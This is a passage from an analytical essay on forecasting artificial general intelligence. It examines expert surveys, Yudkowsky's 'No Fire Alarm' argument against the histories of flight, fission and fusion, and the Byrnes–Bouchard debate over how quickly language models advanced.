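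Xu concluded that researchers' sense of progress must quicken as computing power grows, with the last few tenfold increases accounting for most of the distance. Xu's example is chimpanzees, which appeared after more than 99% of the time that evolution took to produce people and more than 90% of the growth in brain size. Yet hardly anyone would rate an AI with a chimpanzee's abilities as 90% of the way to human level. Hanson's account of human origins is surprisingly similar, because he too thought a small step had led to an enormous difference. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson* (2019), he said that human brains differ only modestly from those of chimpanzees, and that small improvements carried our ancestors past a threshold where they could accumulate culture, which he credited with most of what followed.

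The best answer to the reduction is that computing power may not be what AI lacks. If nobody knows how to build AGI even with unlimited computers, then the figure of 10^76 operations is not absurd, because computing power would accumulate unused while researchers waited for an idea. On this view, Hanson's percentages measure how slowly ideas arrive. This is close to Benson-Tilsen's view of what AGI needs, and Xu's arithmetic does not refute it.

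Hanson would find this defence awkward, however, because he has suggested that better algorithms come mainly from better hardware. In his view, researchers have plenty of decent ideas and need faster machines to try them out. When he wrote about a future economy run by computer emulations of human brains, he converted his forecast of two to four centuries into doublings of the world economy, about twenty in three centuries, and supposed that AI would progress faster if the economy doubled faster. On that view, progress follows the growth of inputs, so the absurdly large inputs are part of the forecast.

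Researchers' opinions lean the same way. The 2023 survey asked how much less AI would have progressed over the previous decade if there had been half as much of any one of five inputs. Respondents thought halving the fall in the cost of computing (on a logarithmic scale) would have slowed AI more than halving any other input, including progress in algorithms. Grace and colleagues suspect some respondents misunderstood the question, since unusually many answered 0% or 100%, so the result is only modest support for Xu.

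In the 2019 interview, Hanson still thought human-level AI was at least a century away, and perhaps several. The boom of the time looked to him much like earlier ones, when people had also pointed to impressive demonstrations. He granted that DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo was a larger jump than usual, but said it was no larger than others in seventy years of computing. He added that past experience is a guide only while AI stays in a "similar regime", with similar problems, tools, people and incentives.

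That condition has very probably failed, at least for language. Kautz's estimate of 10% in 2016 implied human-level language processing in about 2196, and Cardie's 20% implied 2093. Both researchers may have judged the previous twenty years correctly, but a new approach to language then made more progress in a decade than the old ones had in two. Dividing twenty years by a percentage did not predict this, and it left out the reports of acceleration that gave some warning.

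### Asking researchers for a date

Around the time Hanson was collecting his first answers, Müller and Bostrom (2016), in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, asked experts directly when they expected human-level AI. The median respondent gave a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence by 2040 to 2050 and a 90% chance by 2075, which is centuries sooner than Hanson's division suggests.

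Hanson knew of such answers but distrusted them, arguing that a question about AI in general invites abstract thinking, in which people overlook messy details. For example, someone may be sure they will someday have a happy marriage but unsure whether their current relationship will last the week. A researcher who has worked on the same hard problems for twenty years knows what remains unsolved, and Hanson wanted to base the forecast on that knowledge.

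The 2016 survey offers strong evidence that direct answers are unstable. AI Impacts asked two groups of researchers about the same event in different ways. One group gave a date for *high-level machine intelligence*, when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. This standard is more demanding than AGI because it includes physical tasks and cost. The other group first considered particular jobs, such as truck driver and surgeon, and then gave a date for the *full automation of labor*, when machines can do every occupation better and more cheaply. The first group gave even odds by 2061, and the second by 2138. A machine that can do every task can presumably do every job, so the 77-year gap is hard to attribute to anything except how AI Impacts asked.

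| Survey | Even odds of high-level machine intelligence | Even odds of full automation of labor |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2138 |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 |

Smaller changes of wording also affect the estimates. In 2023, some researchers named the year by which they saw a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence, while others gave its probability by certain fixed years. The estimated wait was 17 years with the first format and 34 with the second.

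These surveys give Hanson's explanation mixed support. People who thought about particular jobs first gave much later dates, and may well have been reminded of obstacles, as he would predict. But his own concrete question, about progress in the respondent's subfield, did not have that effect in the larger samples. In 2016 the median was 2056 for both his question and one version of the direct question. In 2023 his question gave 19 years and the direct question gave 24. Experience also had no significant effect on the direct forecasts in 2023, although it mattered a great deal in the extrapolations.

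The shift between 2022 and 2023 is the largest in the series. From 2016 to 2022, the estimated date for high-level machine intelligence moved only one year earlier. In the fourteen months to October 2023, it moved thirteen years earlier, and the date for full automation moved 48 years earlier. Grace and colleagues had expanded the survey from two publication venues to six, but researchers from the original two gave answers very similar to those of the others, so the new sample probably does not explain the change. OpenAI released ChatGPT between the surveys, and respondents were presumably reacting to it and to that year's other advances.

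Reacting to new evidence is sensible, but a thirteen-year revision in little over a year also shows that researchers were not very confident in the earlier date. Only 7.6% of the 2023 respondents said they had thought "a great deal" about when such machines would arrive. Grace and colleagues point out that being experts in building AI does not make them experts in forecasting it.

### How the forecasts have fared

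The surveys also asked about narrower milestones, many of which AI has since reached. In *Through a Glass Darkly*, Scott Alexander scored these forecasts in 2023 and found that the 2016 respondents had done well. Of the milestones he could grade, AI had reached six sooner than their median forecast, and six it had reached later or had not yet reached. The respondents had also predicted that AI would write a good high school history essay in 2023.

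The researchers surveyed in 2022 made much worse forecasts. AI had reached nine milestones before their median dates and none after. They expected AI to be good enough to win the World Series of Poker in 2027, though a program had already beaten a former champion in 2019. ChatGPT, which appeared about three months after the survey closed, reached five milestones that they had expected to take between four and ten years.

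The count of nine milestones reached early and none late somewhat overstates how slow the forecasts were. The earliest median date on the 2022 list was 2024, so no milestone could yet be late in 2023. A fairer test uses the dates by which respondents saw only a 10% chance of reaching each milestone. If they were well calibrated, AI should have beaten those dates on about three of the 32 milestones at most, but it beat them on eight. Although the respondents were not wrong about everything, they expected slower progress than occurred, by a margin that is hard to attribute to chance.

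Alexander suspects that many respondents were not really forecasting. They may have used a number of years to express how hard a task sounds, giving a few years for easy tasks and about fifty for the hardest. That would explain the pattern behind *Platt's law*, the joke, named after the writer Charles Platt, that AI is always about thirty years away. Between 2016 and 2022, the predicted date for the median milestone moved three years later. It would not have moved if researchers had kept to the same date, and would have moved six years if they had kept to the same wait. People who answer this way may turn out to be right by luck, but they would look foolish if asked again just before the event, because they would still predict the same wait.

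AI Impacts ran the survey again in December 2024 and published the results as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, whose subtitle includes the words "sooner than we thought". The median respondent expected AI to solve a famous open problem in mathematics, such as a Millennium Prize problem, in about 2054, according to *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026). OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof came in September 2026, some 28 years earlier. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* reports that another panel of experts was deeply divided in 2025, with a quarter of them giving AI an 81% chance of solving a Millennium Prize problem by 2040 and another quarter giving it 30%.

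Todd, who sits on that panel, scored its forecasts for the previous 18 months and found that the AI experts had mostly underestimated progress, and that the professional-grade forecasters known as superforecasters had underestimated it even more. Todd's own forecasts were among the more optimistic but still too low. They had AI scoring 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026, and it reached 40% a year before that. Todd attributes part of the error to judging benchmark gains in points instead of in proportion, much as Xu's saver does with dollars.

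Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports the panel's latest dates for AGI, given in April and May 2026. The median was 2050 among experts, with a quarter of the probability before 2039, and 2047 among superforecasters. The experts' date is later than the 2047 of the 2023 survey, despite three years of rapid progress, but the two groups were answering different questions. The panel's AGI has to outperform strong professionals only at work that is mainly non-physical, which should make it easier to reach. However, the panel was predicting when most of its own members would agree that AGI exists, and they may be slow to agree. The dates also assume that they will agree before 2100, to which the median expert gave an 80% chance.

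If researchers have underestimated AI on most of the questions that events have settled, their dates for AGI are probably too late as well, though it is difficult to judge from the milestones by how much. Alexander found a correlation of only 0.1 to 0.2 between the order in which the 2022 respondents expected AI to master tasks and the order in which it did, so they had little basis for saying how far away AGI is. They expected AI to master the video game Angry Birds first, but it had still not done so when Alexander wrote, even though it had learned to write essays and answer open-ended questions.

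## How powered flight and nuclear fission looked a few years before they arrived

The researchers surveyed in 2022 expected AI to advance more slowly than it did. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which works on the dangers of advanced AI, had argued in 2017 that experts commonly make this mistake. He wrote in *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* that important technologies have very often seemed decades away five years before they appeared, even to the scientists closest to them.

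The title of Eliezer Yudkowsky's essay "There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence" alludes to a 1968 experiment in which the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley let smoke into a room where students were answering a questionnaire. Students reacted 75% of the time when alone, but only 10% of the time when sitting with two actors who ignored the smoke. Yudkowsky thinks a fire alarm gets people out of a building mainly because it frees them from the fear of looking foolish. He predicted that nothing would do this for AGI, because people could dispute every sign of it until it existed.

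### What "I don't see how to do it" is worth as evidence

In Yudkowsky's view, an expert who puts a technology fifty years off is usually reporting a feeling of not seeing how to do it. People have that feeling fifty years before a breakthrough, and they still have it two years before. If E is an expert's remark that nobody knows how to build AGI, then hearing it changes the odds that AGI is near as follows:

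new odds = old odds × P(E if AGI is near) / P(E if AGI is far)

Suppose a forecaster gives AGI within five years a 20% chance, and experts always make the remark when AGI is more than five years away. If they also make it 90% of the time when AGI is within five years, hearing it lowers the forecast only to about 18%. If they make it just 30% of the time when AGI is that close, the forecast falls to 7%. Yudkowsky's argument depends on something like the first case, and he uses the history of flight and nuclear energy to show that it is realistic.

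### What Wright, Rutherford and Fermi said

Yudkowsky's examples are Wilbur Wright, Ernest Rutherford and Enrico Fermi. The table adds the physicists Niels Bohr and Leo Szilard. For the nuclear cases, the last column gives the time until the first self-sustaining chain reaction, which Fermi's team achieved in Chicago on 2 December 1942.

| Date | Person | Position | Time left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1901 | Wright | People will not fly for 50 years | About 2 years |
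| September 1933 | Rutherford | Atomic power by present means is "moonshine" | 9 years |
| January 1936 | Bohr | Atomic power looks more remote as knowledge grows | 7 years |
| December 1938 | Szilard | Gives up his patent on a chain reaction | 4 years |
| February 1939 | Fermi | A chain reaction in uranium has a 10% chance | Almost 4 years |

Wright's remark comes from his own later account, a speech of November 1908 reprinted in Great Aviation Quotes' *Predictions*. He admitted telling his brother Orville in 1901 that men would not fly for fifty years, and joked that the shock of being wrong had made him avoid predictions ever since. Time magazine reports that he said "a thousand years", shortly after a glider test, so the exact number deserves little weight.

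The glider had produced far less lift than the brothers had calculated. That autumn they built a wind tunnel to find out why, and by late 1902 they had a glider they could steer. Wright therefore made the remark at a low point, and a year later he had good reason to be more hopeful. Yudkowsky also calls the 1903 machine the first heavier-than-air flyer, but the brothers' gliders were already heavier than air, and in 1903 they added an engine.

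Outsiders took much longer than the Wright brothers to believe in powered flight. The brothers made their first official public flights in 1908, and Air & Space Magazine's *I Have Today Seen Wilbur Wright and his Great White Bird* quotes Orville as saying that almost no one believed in flight before seeing it.

The essay is least accurate about Rutherford. It says he dismissed the idea of getting net energy from atomic *fission*, the splitting of heavy nuclei, but nobody knew of fission in 1933. *Atomic Transmutation* (1933), the journal Nature's report of his talk, shows that he was discussing how to change one element into another by firing particles at it. According to *Nuclear Fission* (Badash, Hodes and Tiddens, 1986), about one proton in a hundred million hit a lithium nucleus in such experiments, and each hit released some 17 million electron volts. If every proton carried a million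 electron volts, the experiment used about six million times as much energy as it released.

Rutherford was right about proton beams, and he limited his verdict to what was possible "with the means at present at our disposal and with our present knowledge". The Evening Star's *Marsh of Science* (1933), in New Zealand, left out that qualification. By 1936 he was saying that slow neutrons opened up new possibilities, if someone could find a way to produce them in quantity using little energy. *Advent calendar #23* (2011), a post on the physics blog Backreaction, summarises the historian John Jenkin's view that Rutherford deliberately played down atomic energy because he feared a new weapon. If Jenkin is right, the moonshine remark is poor evidence of how distant Rutherford thought atomic power was.

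Szilard is a much better example for Yudkowsky. Rutherford's speech had set him thinking about chain reactions, in which each nuclear reaction triggers the next, and in 1934 he applied for a patent on one. Few people took the idea more seriously, and he spent years looking for an element that would work. In the last days of 1938 he gave up and wrote to the British Admiralty to withdraw the patent. That same month, two chemists in Berlin, Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann, found that uranium bombarded with neutrons produced barium. The barium came from fission, the reaction Szilard needed, and a month later he cabled the Admiralty to ignore his letter.

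Fermi's pessimism did not last long. Around 1 February 1939, Szilard proposed that physicists keep their work on chain reactions secret, and Fermi answered "Nuts!" *When Leo Szilard Saw the Future*, from *If Anyone Builds It*, retells Szilard's recollection that Fermi called a chain reaction a remote possibility and explained that by "remote" he meant 10%. Yudkowsky turns this into 90% confidence that a chain reaction in uranium was impossible. That follows arithmetically, but Fermi was guessing the result of an experiment nobody had done yet. By March, he and others had evidence that splitting uranium releases additional neutrons, and Badash and colleagues report that he then reassessed his position.

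The essay dates Fermi's estimate to three years before the Chicago reaction, but the gap was nearly four years. Yudkowsky also believes Fermi said nuclear power was fifty years off a year after giving that estimate, but admits he lost the citation. The remark would be surprising, since Fermi was by then working towards a reactor, and it should carry no weight without a source.

Yudkowsky also claims that the newspapers of the time show people failing to recognise the signs. This is true of the years before fission, when prominent scientists argued in public for decades about whether anyone would ever harness the atom. The biologist J. B. S. Haldane thought in 1924 that people would travel to the Moon first. The claim is much less true of 1939. On the night John Dunning's group at Columbia confirmed fission, Dunning wrote in his notebook, "Here is real atomic energy!" Within weeks newspapers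 and magazines were discussing power plants and bombs. Physicists had certainly seen the sign, though they disagreed about what it meant. Bohr still thought in April that making a bomb would take the entire efforts of a country.

### Insiders, better tools and two-year predictions

One reason experts misjudge the distance to a breakthrough, according to Yudkowsky, is that its date depends on the people who know most, while most experts judge from their own knowledge. Even while Fermi's reactor was running at the University of Chicago, a physicist outside the project could still have thought such a reactor was fifty years away. AI has a similar gap, since the leading laboratories have stronger models than the public can use. But inside knowledge helped much more after the discovery of fission than before it. In early December 1938, Szilard could not have learned from insiders that the discovery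 was close, because the people who were about to make it did not expect it either.

Another reason is that tools improve. Yudkowsky asked on Twitter how long ago the whole research community would have struggled to do what one computer science graduate could now do with neural networks in a week. The most common answer was five years. A researcher who judges the distance to AGI by how hard the work feels today will therefore overestimate it. Such errors can be large. Physicists never had to make Rutherford's proton beams six million times more efficient, because they could use neutrons, which have no electric charge and so aren't repelled by the nucleus. Still, we can't infer how much work remains from the fact that tools improve, only that it will go faster than it would today.

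Yudkowsky's third reason comes from a conference where a panel of well-known AI researchers mostly agreed that AGI was very far off. He asked them to name the least impressive thing they were very confident AI could not do within two years. After a silence, two of them answered, rather tentatively. One named a robot that puts away dishes from a dishwasher without breaking them. The other named *Winograd schemas*, short puzzles about what a pronoun refers to. For example, a trophy does not fit in a suitcase because "it" is too big, and the system has to say whether "it" is the trophy or the suitcase. Changing "big" to "small" reverses the answer, so the puzzle seems to require some knowledge of how objects fit together.

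The best systems then scored 50 to 60%, where guessing gives 50%, and the panellist was confident that none would reach 80 or 90% in two years. A few months later a new method reached about 70%. The prediction barely held for the two years. Kocijan and colleagues report in *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (2022) that several language models had scored above 90% by 2019, but they don't take this as proof that the models had common sense. Like chess, the puzzles turned out to require less of the ability they were meant to test.

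The panellists could reasonably be confident that AGI was more than two years away, even if they hesitated to name any one thing AI would be unable to do by then. Yudkowsky concluded that anyone who can say what AI will be unable to do in ten years should easily be able to say what it will be unable to do in two, but this doesn't quite follow. Suppose AGI requires ten abilities, and each has a 50% chance of arriving within two years. An expert could not confidently rule out any one of them, but if they arrive independently, the chance of getting all ten is about 0.1%. The panellists' confidence would depend on the abilities being independent, though, and a single new method can deliver many of them together.

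### When the expected wait never gets shorter

A simple model shows how a forecaster could say "fifty years" every year until the breakthrough without ever making a mistake. Suppose that each year brings the same chance p of success, whatever happened in earlier years. Then

expected wait = 1 / p

chance of success within n years = 1 − (1 − p)^n

If the chance of success is 2% each year, the expected wait is 50 years. After thirty years without success, it is still 50 years, because the yearly chance hasn't changed. One of the essay's readers compared this to rolling a twenty-sided die until it shows a 1. Even just before the successful roll, you should expect to need twenty more rolls.

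Under this model, an expected wait of 50 years still leaves an almost 10% chance of success within five years and an even chance within about 34. The model also explains how forecasters could reasonably have spent decades predicting that AI was about the same number of years away.

A constant yearly chance of success fits research best when success depends on one discovery that nobody can foresee. Fission came close to this case. According to Badash and colleagues, the optimists had all hoped to make known processes more efficient, and nobody anticipated a new phenomenon. Even so, the yearly chance was probably not constant. It must have risen after James Chadwick discovered the neutron in 1932, and again in 1934, when Fermi's group in Rome began firing neutrons at uranium. The group was already splitting uranium then, but mistook the products for new, heavier elements.

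The model fits badly when success takes a series of steps that people can count. If a project needs ten steps of about five years each, the expected wait is 50 years at the start and 10 years after the eighth step. Work on the nuclear reactor was like this from 1939 onwards, because physicists could track their progress by the average number of new fissions that the neutrons from each fission caused. A chain reaction keeps going only if that number is at least 1. Fermi later recalled that a small difference in the number might have decided whether a chain reaction was possible at all. His first large test at Columbia, in 1941, gave 0.87, and purer materials raised the figure above 1 the next year. Physicists knew from theory what to measure and what value they needed, but no theory of intelligence provides such a measure or target for AGI.

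Yudkowsky's view lies between these two. He expects AGI to take several more insights, but thinks that after each one we still won't know how many remain. If each insight has a one in five chance of being the last one needed, the expected number remaining is five at the start and still five after any number of insights that aren't enough. Researchers could then make great progress without AGI appearing any closer.

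The model also assumes that we know p, the yearly chance of success. If we don't, a long wait is evidence that p is low. Suppose p is equally likely to be 10% or 1%, which gives an expected wait of 55 years. After twenty years without success, the probability that p is 10% falls from 50% to about 13%, and the expected further wait rises to 88 years. So decades of failure in a field are some reason to expect a longer wait than before, provided that the effort and the tools have stayed much the same. In AI both have grown enormously, which weakens the inference.

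### Fusion and other technologies

All of Yudkowsky's examples are technologies that arrived. They show that experts can fail to see a breakthrough coming, but we can't use them alone to estimate how often a technology that seems decades away really is. For that we also need cases where the technology didn't arrive soon, such as fusion power.

In 1922 the physicist Francis Aston told the British Association that fusing the hydrogen in a pint of water would release enough energy to drive an ocean liner across the Atlantic and back. Rutherford and two colleagues fused nuclei of heavy hydrogen in 1934, but the process used far more energy than it released. In 1955 Homi Bhabha predicted that people would learn to control fusion energy within two decades. In December 2022 the National Ignition Facility in California got more energy out of a fuel target than its lasers had delivered to it, 3.15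 megajoules against 2.05. The lasers had drawn about 300 megajoules from the grid, however, and no fusion plant yet sells electricity.

Bhabha was too optimistic about fusion, whereas Wright had been too pessimistic about flight. Many fusion researchers of the 1950s thought they could see how to build a power plant, but they were still many decades from having one. An expert's confidence about how to build a technology can therefore be as misleading as an expert's failure to see how.

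Fusion also provided an unusually good argument from past progress. Physicists rate a fusion device by multiplying the density of its fuel, the temperature, and the time the fuel holds its heat. They know roughly what value of this *triple product* a power plant needs, so the scale and endpoint premises were both in good order. By a common estimate, magnetic fusion devices raised the triple product about ten-thousandfold in the thirty years to the late 1990s, and needed only about six times more. The exponential formula then gives

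T = 30 × ln 6 / ln 10,000 ≈ 6 years

More than 25 years later, magnetic devices still haven't closed the gap. The next step required a much larger machine, ITER, which an international partnership is still building in France. The rate premise failed, largely because of cost and delay, which Papert would have called an economic barrier. Measured progress towards a known goal can stall when the next step costs far more than the last.

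*Discontinuous Progress in History* (2020), a study by AI Impacts, looked for cases where a technology suddenly jumped ahead of its trend. It examined nearly forty measures, such as the height of buildings and the length of bridges, and found ten events that each clearly advanced a measure by more than a century of progress at the earlier rate. The first nuclear weapons raised the energy released per unit weight of explosive by about 7,000 years of progress at the earlier rate. The first non-stop transatlantic flight, in 1919, is also among the ten, but the Wrights' 1903 flight is not.

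AI Impacts looked for measures that were likely to contain jumps, so jumps are probably rarer than its count suggests. Still, a slow trend doesn't rule one out. A jump in a measure also doesn't have to be a surprise, since physicists were openly discussing the atomic bomb six years before the first one exploded.

### Weak evidence and confident forecasts

Sarah Constantin, who was working on applications of machine learning, replied to Yudkowsky's essay soon after it appeared. Constantin accepted that there would be no fire alarm, but objected that absence of evidence is still weak evidence of absence. A secret project might always be far ahead of the published research, but Constantin would then have expected new papers to look different. About half of them were surprising for what AI could already do, and the other half for what it still couldn't.

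Constantin is right on this point, and Yudkowsky's argument can accommodate it. In the example where an expert is almost equally likely to make the same remark whether AGI is near or far, hearing it still lowers the chance of AGI within five years from 20% to 18%. Ten independent remarks of the same strength would lower it to 8%. But experts who read the same papers and use the same tools are far from independent, so hearing the remark from many of them may add little to hearing it from one.

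Constantin also gave a more specific reason for doubt: AGI would need new concepts as well as larger versions of existing systems. Constantin was confident that AGI would not arrive within five to ten years using only ideas published by 2017. Later research can test a claim like this, which makes it more useful than a general sense that AGI is far away.

Yudkowsky's argument counts just as much against confident forecasts that AGI is near. If experts would say "I don't see how to do it" whether AGI was near or far, their saying it is little evidence either way. Citing Wilbur Wright to show that AGI must be close is the same mistake as citing an expert's "fifty years" to show that it must be far. Yudkowsky accepts this, and suggests that the best forecasters of past technologies would have said "Could be tomorrow, could be decades" all along.

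He goes further and says that confident predictions of the date are rarely possible more than a year or two ahead. The historical cases show that a general sense of difficulty is a poor guide, but they don't establish this stronger claim. Fermi changed his mind within weeks once he had a measurement that bore directly on the question. We can only tell whether AI has a comparable measurement by examining the measurements themselves.

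Yudkowsky was also too quick to dismiss one possible sign. Some researchers had said they would believe AGI was imminent when an AI seemed smart in conversation, and he remarked that such an AI would already be an AGI. ChatGPT seemed smart to many people in 2022, but few of them concluded that it was AGI. His prediction that people would keep disagreeing has held up better, since they still disagreed when OpenAI announced the AGI era in September 2026.

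## Language models since 2018 as evidence of how fast a new approach can develop

Flight and fission show that experts can miss a breakthrough shortly before it happens. Language models are the closest example for a separate question, which is how fast an obscure approach to AI can develop once it starts to work. In October 2025, Steven Byrnes and Yarrow Bouchard debated how much can be inferred from this example.

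Bouchard had written that AGI by 2032 was extremely unlikely, mainly because language models would not lead to it. Bouchard expected researchers to find a better approach eventually, but thought that even if they found it soon, they were extremely unlikely to get from the first idea to a working AGI within seven years. Byrnes also doubts that language models will become AGI, so he left most of Bouchard's argument alone and disputed the claim about seven years.

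Byrnes asked Bouchard to imagine hearing a forecast in 2018 about an approach to AI that consisted of little more than a paper or two and that hardly anyone took seriously. Seven years later, there would be 40,000 papers about it, and companies would have spent hundreds of billions of dollars on it. In 2018, the world's experts could not build an AI that passed an eighth-grade science test, meant for pupils of about 13. By 2025, the new approach would produce AI that could pass PhD qualifying exams in every field and do well at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading contest for school pupils. Byrnes thought Bouchard would have called this forecast extremely unlikely too, even though it came true.

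### What AI could do in 2018 and in 2025

The obscure paper was the first one on GPT, *Improving Language Understanding by Generative Pre-Training*, by Radford, Narasimhan and colleagues. They trained a neural network to predict the next word in about 7,000 unpublished books, then trained it further on labelled examples of each task. It set records on 9 of 12 sets of language tasks. It scored 59.0% on reading questions from middle and high school exams, where the previous best was 53.3%. It chose the right ending for a short story from two options 86.5% of the time, up from 77.6%. These were large gains for the field, but the model did worse than an older system on one test of whether a sentence follows from another.

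Byrnes was also right about the science tests. *Moving Beyond the Turing Test with the Allen AI Science Challenge* (Schoenick, Clark and colleagues, 2016) describes a competition in which 780 teams built programs to answer eighth-grade multiple-choice questions. The winner scored 59.3%, compared with 25% for guessing and about 41% for searching Wikipedia. All three prizewinners thought that reaching 80% would take deeper reasoning about what the questions meant. *Think you have Solved Question Answering?* (Clark, Cowhey and colleagues, 2018) presents 2,590 school science questions that two simple programs had both got wrong. Leading neural networks did no better on them than guessing.

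The science test, however, lasted far less than seven years. Clark, Etzioni and colleagues (2019), in *From 'F' to 'A' on the N.Y. Regents Science Exams*, reported that their system Aristo scored 91.6% on New York's eighth-grade exam, mostly thanks to new language models. They tested it only on multiple-choice questions without diagrams, which make up about a quarter of the exam. Still, within four years Aristo reached a score that the 2016 prizewinners had thought would require a different kind of system.

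The IMO is much harder, because contestants have to write full proofs for six new problems. In 2024, two Google DeepMind systems scored 28 points out of 42, but experts first had to translate the problems into a formal language, and the computation took two to three days. *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard* (Luong and Lockhart, 2025) reports that a version of the company's Gemini model scored 35 a year later. The model worked from the official wording and finished within the 4.5 hours that contestants get, and the contest's coordinators marked its proofs. *RedNote’s AI model is first to achieve flawless score at maths Olympiad* (Chen, 2026) reports that an OpenAI model also scored 35 in 2025, and that a model from the Chinese company RedNote scored all 42 points in July 2026.

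The Gemini model differed from the 2018 network in more than size. Google DeepMind had also trained it further on multi-step problems and given it a collection of good solutions and some general hints about IMO problems. This does little to weaken Byrnes's argument, which is about how far researchers can take an approach in seven years, including by improving it.

A science score and an IMO score have no common unit, so we can't calculate a rate of progress from them, but Byrnes's argument requires only that a sensible person in 2018 would have thought the forecast absurd. We can't go back and check, and Bouchard claimed to have taken it for granted in 2018 that a lot could happen in AI in seven years. But the prizewinners' remarks about 80% suggest that Byrnes is right about most people, as does the failure of researchers surveyed in 2022 to foresee what ChatGPT would do a few months later.

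Bouchard disputed one part of the forecast, in which Byrnes had listed the Turing test among the things AI had surpassed by 2025. In that test, a judge questions a machine and a person and tries to tell which is which. Bouchard argued that a judge could set the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, on which the best systems scored under 30%, and Byrnes dropped the point as a distraction. Bouchard's example of what AI couldn't do was soon out of date, because less than a year later GPT-6 Astra did far better on the successor to those puzzles.

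### Under 10%, or merely not certain

Byrnes accused Bouchard of confusing a strong claim with a weak one about the chance that a new approach gets from obscure papers to AGI in as little as seven years. The strong claim is that the chance is below 10%, and the weak claim is that it is not above 90%. Byrnes accepted the weak claim, and the history of language models gives no reason to reject it, since one fast case doesn't make the next one nearly certain. That history does count against the strong claim, because it shows that seven years is long enough for changes that look impossible at the start.

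Bouchard denied retreating to the weak claim and said the comparison was unpersuasive. Byrnes answered that it was meant as suggestive evidence, not proof. Some things in AI take less than seven years and others take more, so a forecaster who knows nothing else might start near 50%. Anyone who starts below 10% needs a reason, and Byrnes complained that Bouchard had given none.

Bouchard eventually agreed that this was a reasonable complaint. The claim rested on an intuition from watching AI develop, and Bouchard already knew how fast language models had improved, so hearing about it again didn't change Bouchard's view. Nobody should count the same evidence twice, but Byrnes was asking whether Bouchard had given it enough weight the first time. Bouchard could have known about the progress and still given it too little weight.

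Bouchard also cited David Deutsch's argument that nobody can predict the content of future science, because predicting a discovery amounts to making it. If that argument rules out assigning probabilities to new approaches to AI, it rules out calling them "extremely unlikely" as well as "likely".

Byrnes and Bouchard disagreed less than the length of their exchange suggests. Byrnes would not have replied if Bouchard had put the chance below 20%. Bouchard called this step "extremely unlikely" without giving a number, but had used the same phrase for AGI by 2032, with a probability well under 0.1%. Byrnes took the phrase to mean the same thing here.

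### When the clock starts

Bouchard's best objection was that the length of time depends on which start and end points you choose. The table compares the first GPT paper with Bouchard's examples. Backpropagation, the standard method of training neural networks, works backwards from their errors. Yann LeCun and Richard Sutton are prominent AI researchers who each published a plan for reaching human-level AI or something like it.

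| Start | End | Years |
|---|---|---|
| Early neural networks, 1943 | AlphaGo beats the Go champion Lee Sedol, 2016 | 73 |
| Early backpropagation, 1970 | Neural networks' breakthrough in image recognition, 2012 | 42 |
| LeCun's plan, 2022 | Human-level AI, by LeCun's own estimate | At least 12 |
| Sutton's plan, 2022 | "Understanding intelligence" by 2030, which Sutton gives a 25% chance | 8 |
| First GPT paper, 2018 | Gold-medal score at the IMO, 2025 | 7 |

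How fast an achievement seems depends on the starting date. The IMO result of 2025 came 7 years after the first GPT paper, but 55 years after early backpropagation and 82 years after the first neural networks, both of which it depended on. Even 2018 is a debatable start for language models. In the GPT paper, Radford and colleagues name two earlier groups that had also trained a network to predict text and then adapted it to a particular task, using an older kind of network that could not take in much text at once.

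Sutton's estimate doesn't support Bouchard much. A 25% chance within eight years is well above 10%, as Byrnes more or less pointed out. However, it isn't clear whether Sutton meant building AGI or only understanding how to build it. Bouchard regarded both researchers' dates as ambitions and thought they were probably too early, because so many AI forecasts had failed.

Byrnes's main answer was that Bouchard had measured from the wrong starting point. Byrnes agreed that it takes much more than seven years to get from the *first* obscure paper to superintelligence, but argued that the relevant period starts with the *last* obscure paper, after which the approach is too impressive to ignore. Many research groups have worked on little-known alternatives to language models for years or decades, and one of them may already have the right idea.

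This comes close to conceding Bouchard's literal claim, which was about the time from "conception" to AGI. But Bouchard needed that claim to rule out AGI by 2032, and it can't do so if the conception may have happened ten years ago. When asked about this, Bouchard said the chance that someone had already found the right approach was basically unknowable. If so, we can infer little about the next seven years from a long average time between conception and AGI.

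The starting point chosen for the count also affects the estimate of how much warning people would get. Byrnes guessed that a new approach would reach AGI within two years of Bouchard finding it alarming, if the alarm came from an obvious sign such as the approach solving problems that language models could not. The history of language models suggests a slower pace. They were already sharply raising scores on school science tests in 2019, six years before the gold-medal score at the IMO.

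### Whether the next approach would be faster

Byrnes thought that a successor to language models would probably take less time to develop than the seven years that had passed since 2018. Researchers now have far more computing power, better software and many more specialists in running programs on thousands of chips at once. With these resources in 2018, they would presumably have built the language models of 2025 sooner.

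Bouchard observed that PyTorch, a widely used software library for neural networks, was already available in 2018. Byrnes replied that it had improved a great deal, and that one feature added in 2023 can make programs run up to twice as fast. Another participant doubted that tools made for one approach would suit the next, and compared this to expecting in 2020 that years of work on Google's search engine would speed up language models.

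Byrnes thought some earlier engineering work had helped a later approach. In the early 2010s engineers built tools for spreading data and computation over many machines, and researchers later used them to train neural networks. Bouchard accepted this for general-purpose tools but doubted that software designed for neural networks would be much use for anything else. How much a successor would gain from existing tools therefore depends on how closely it resembles today's systems, which neither of them could know.

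Bouchard also thought money was an obstacle. Companies and funders spend heavily on mainstream methods and little on unusual ones, so whoever has written the crucial paper may be unable to continue the work. This lack of funding could easily keep a good idea obscure for a long time. It gives less reason to expect slow progress after the idea has produced impressive results, since language models attracted money quickly once they had produced theirs.

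### Speed and distance

Bouchard's other reply was a dilemma. If language models do lead to AGI, seven years was not enough to get there. People who expected AGI soon thought in 2025 that it would take another two to seven years, for a total of nine to fourteen. If language models do not lead to AGI, their history shows only that an approach can make a lot of progress in seven years, which may still not be enough to reach AGI.

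The first half of the dilemma now depends on what counts as AGI. For anyone who accepts OpenAI's announcement of September 2026, the journey from the first GPT paper took about eight years. Byrnes does not think language models are a path to AGI, so the second half is the one that matters here, and Bouchard is right about it. The example shows that a certain speed is possible, but not how far away AGI is. Leaving aside the chance that less progress would do,

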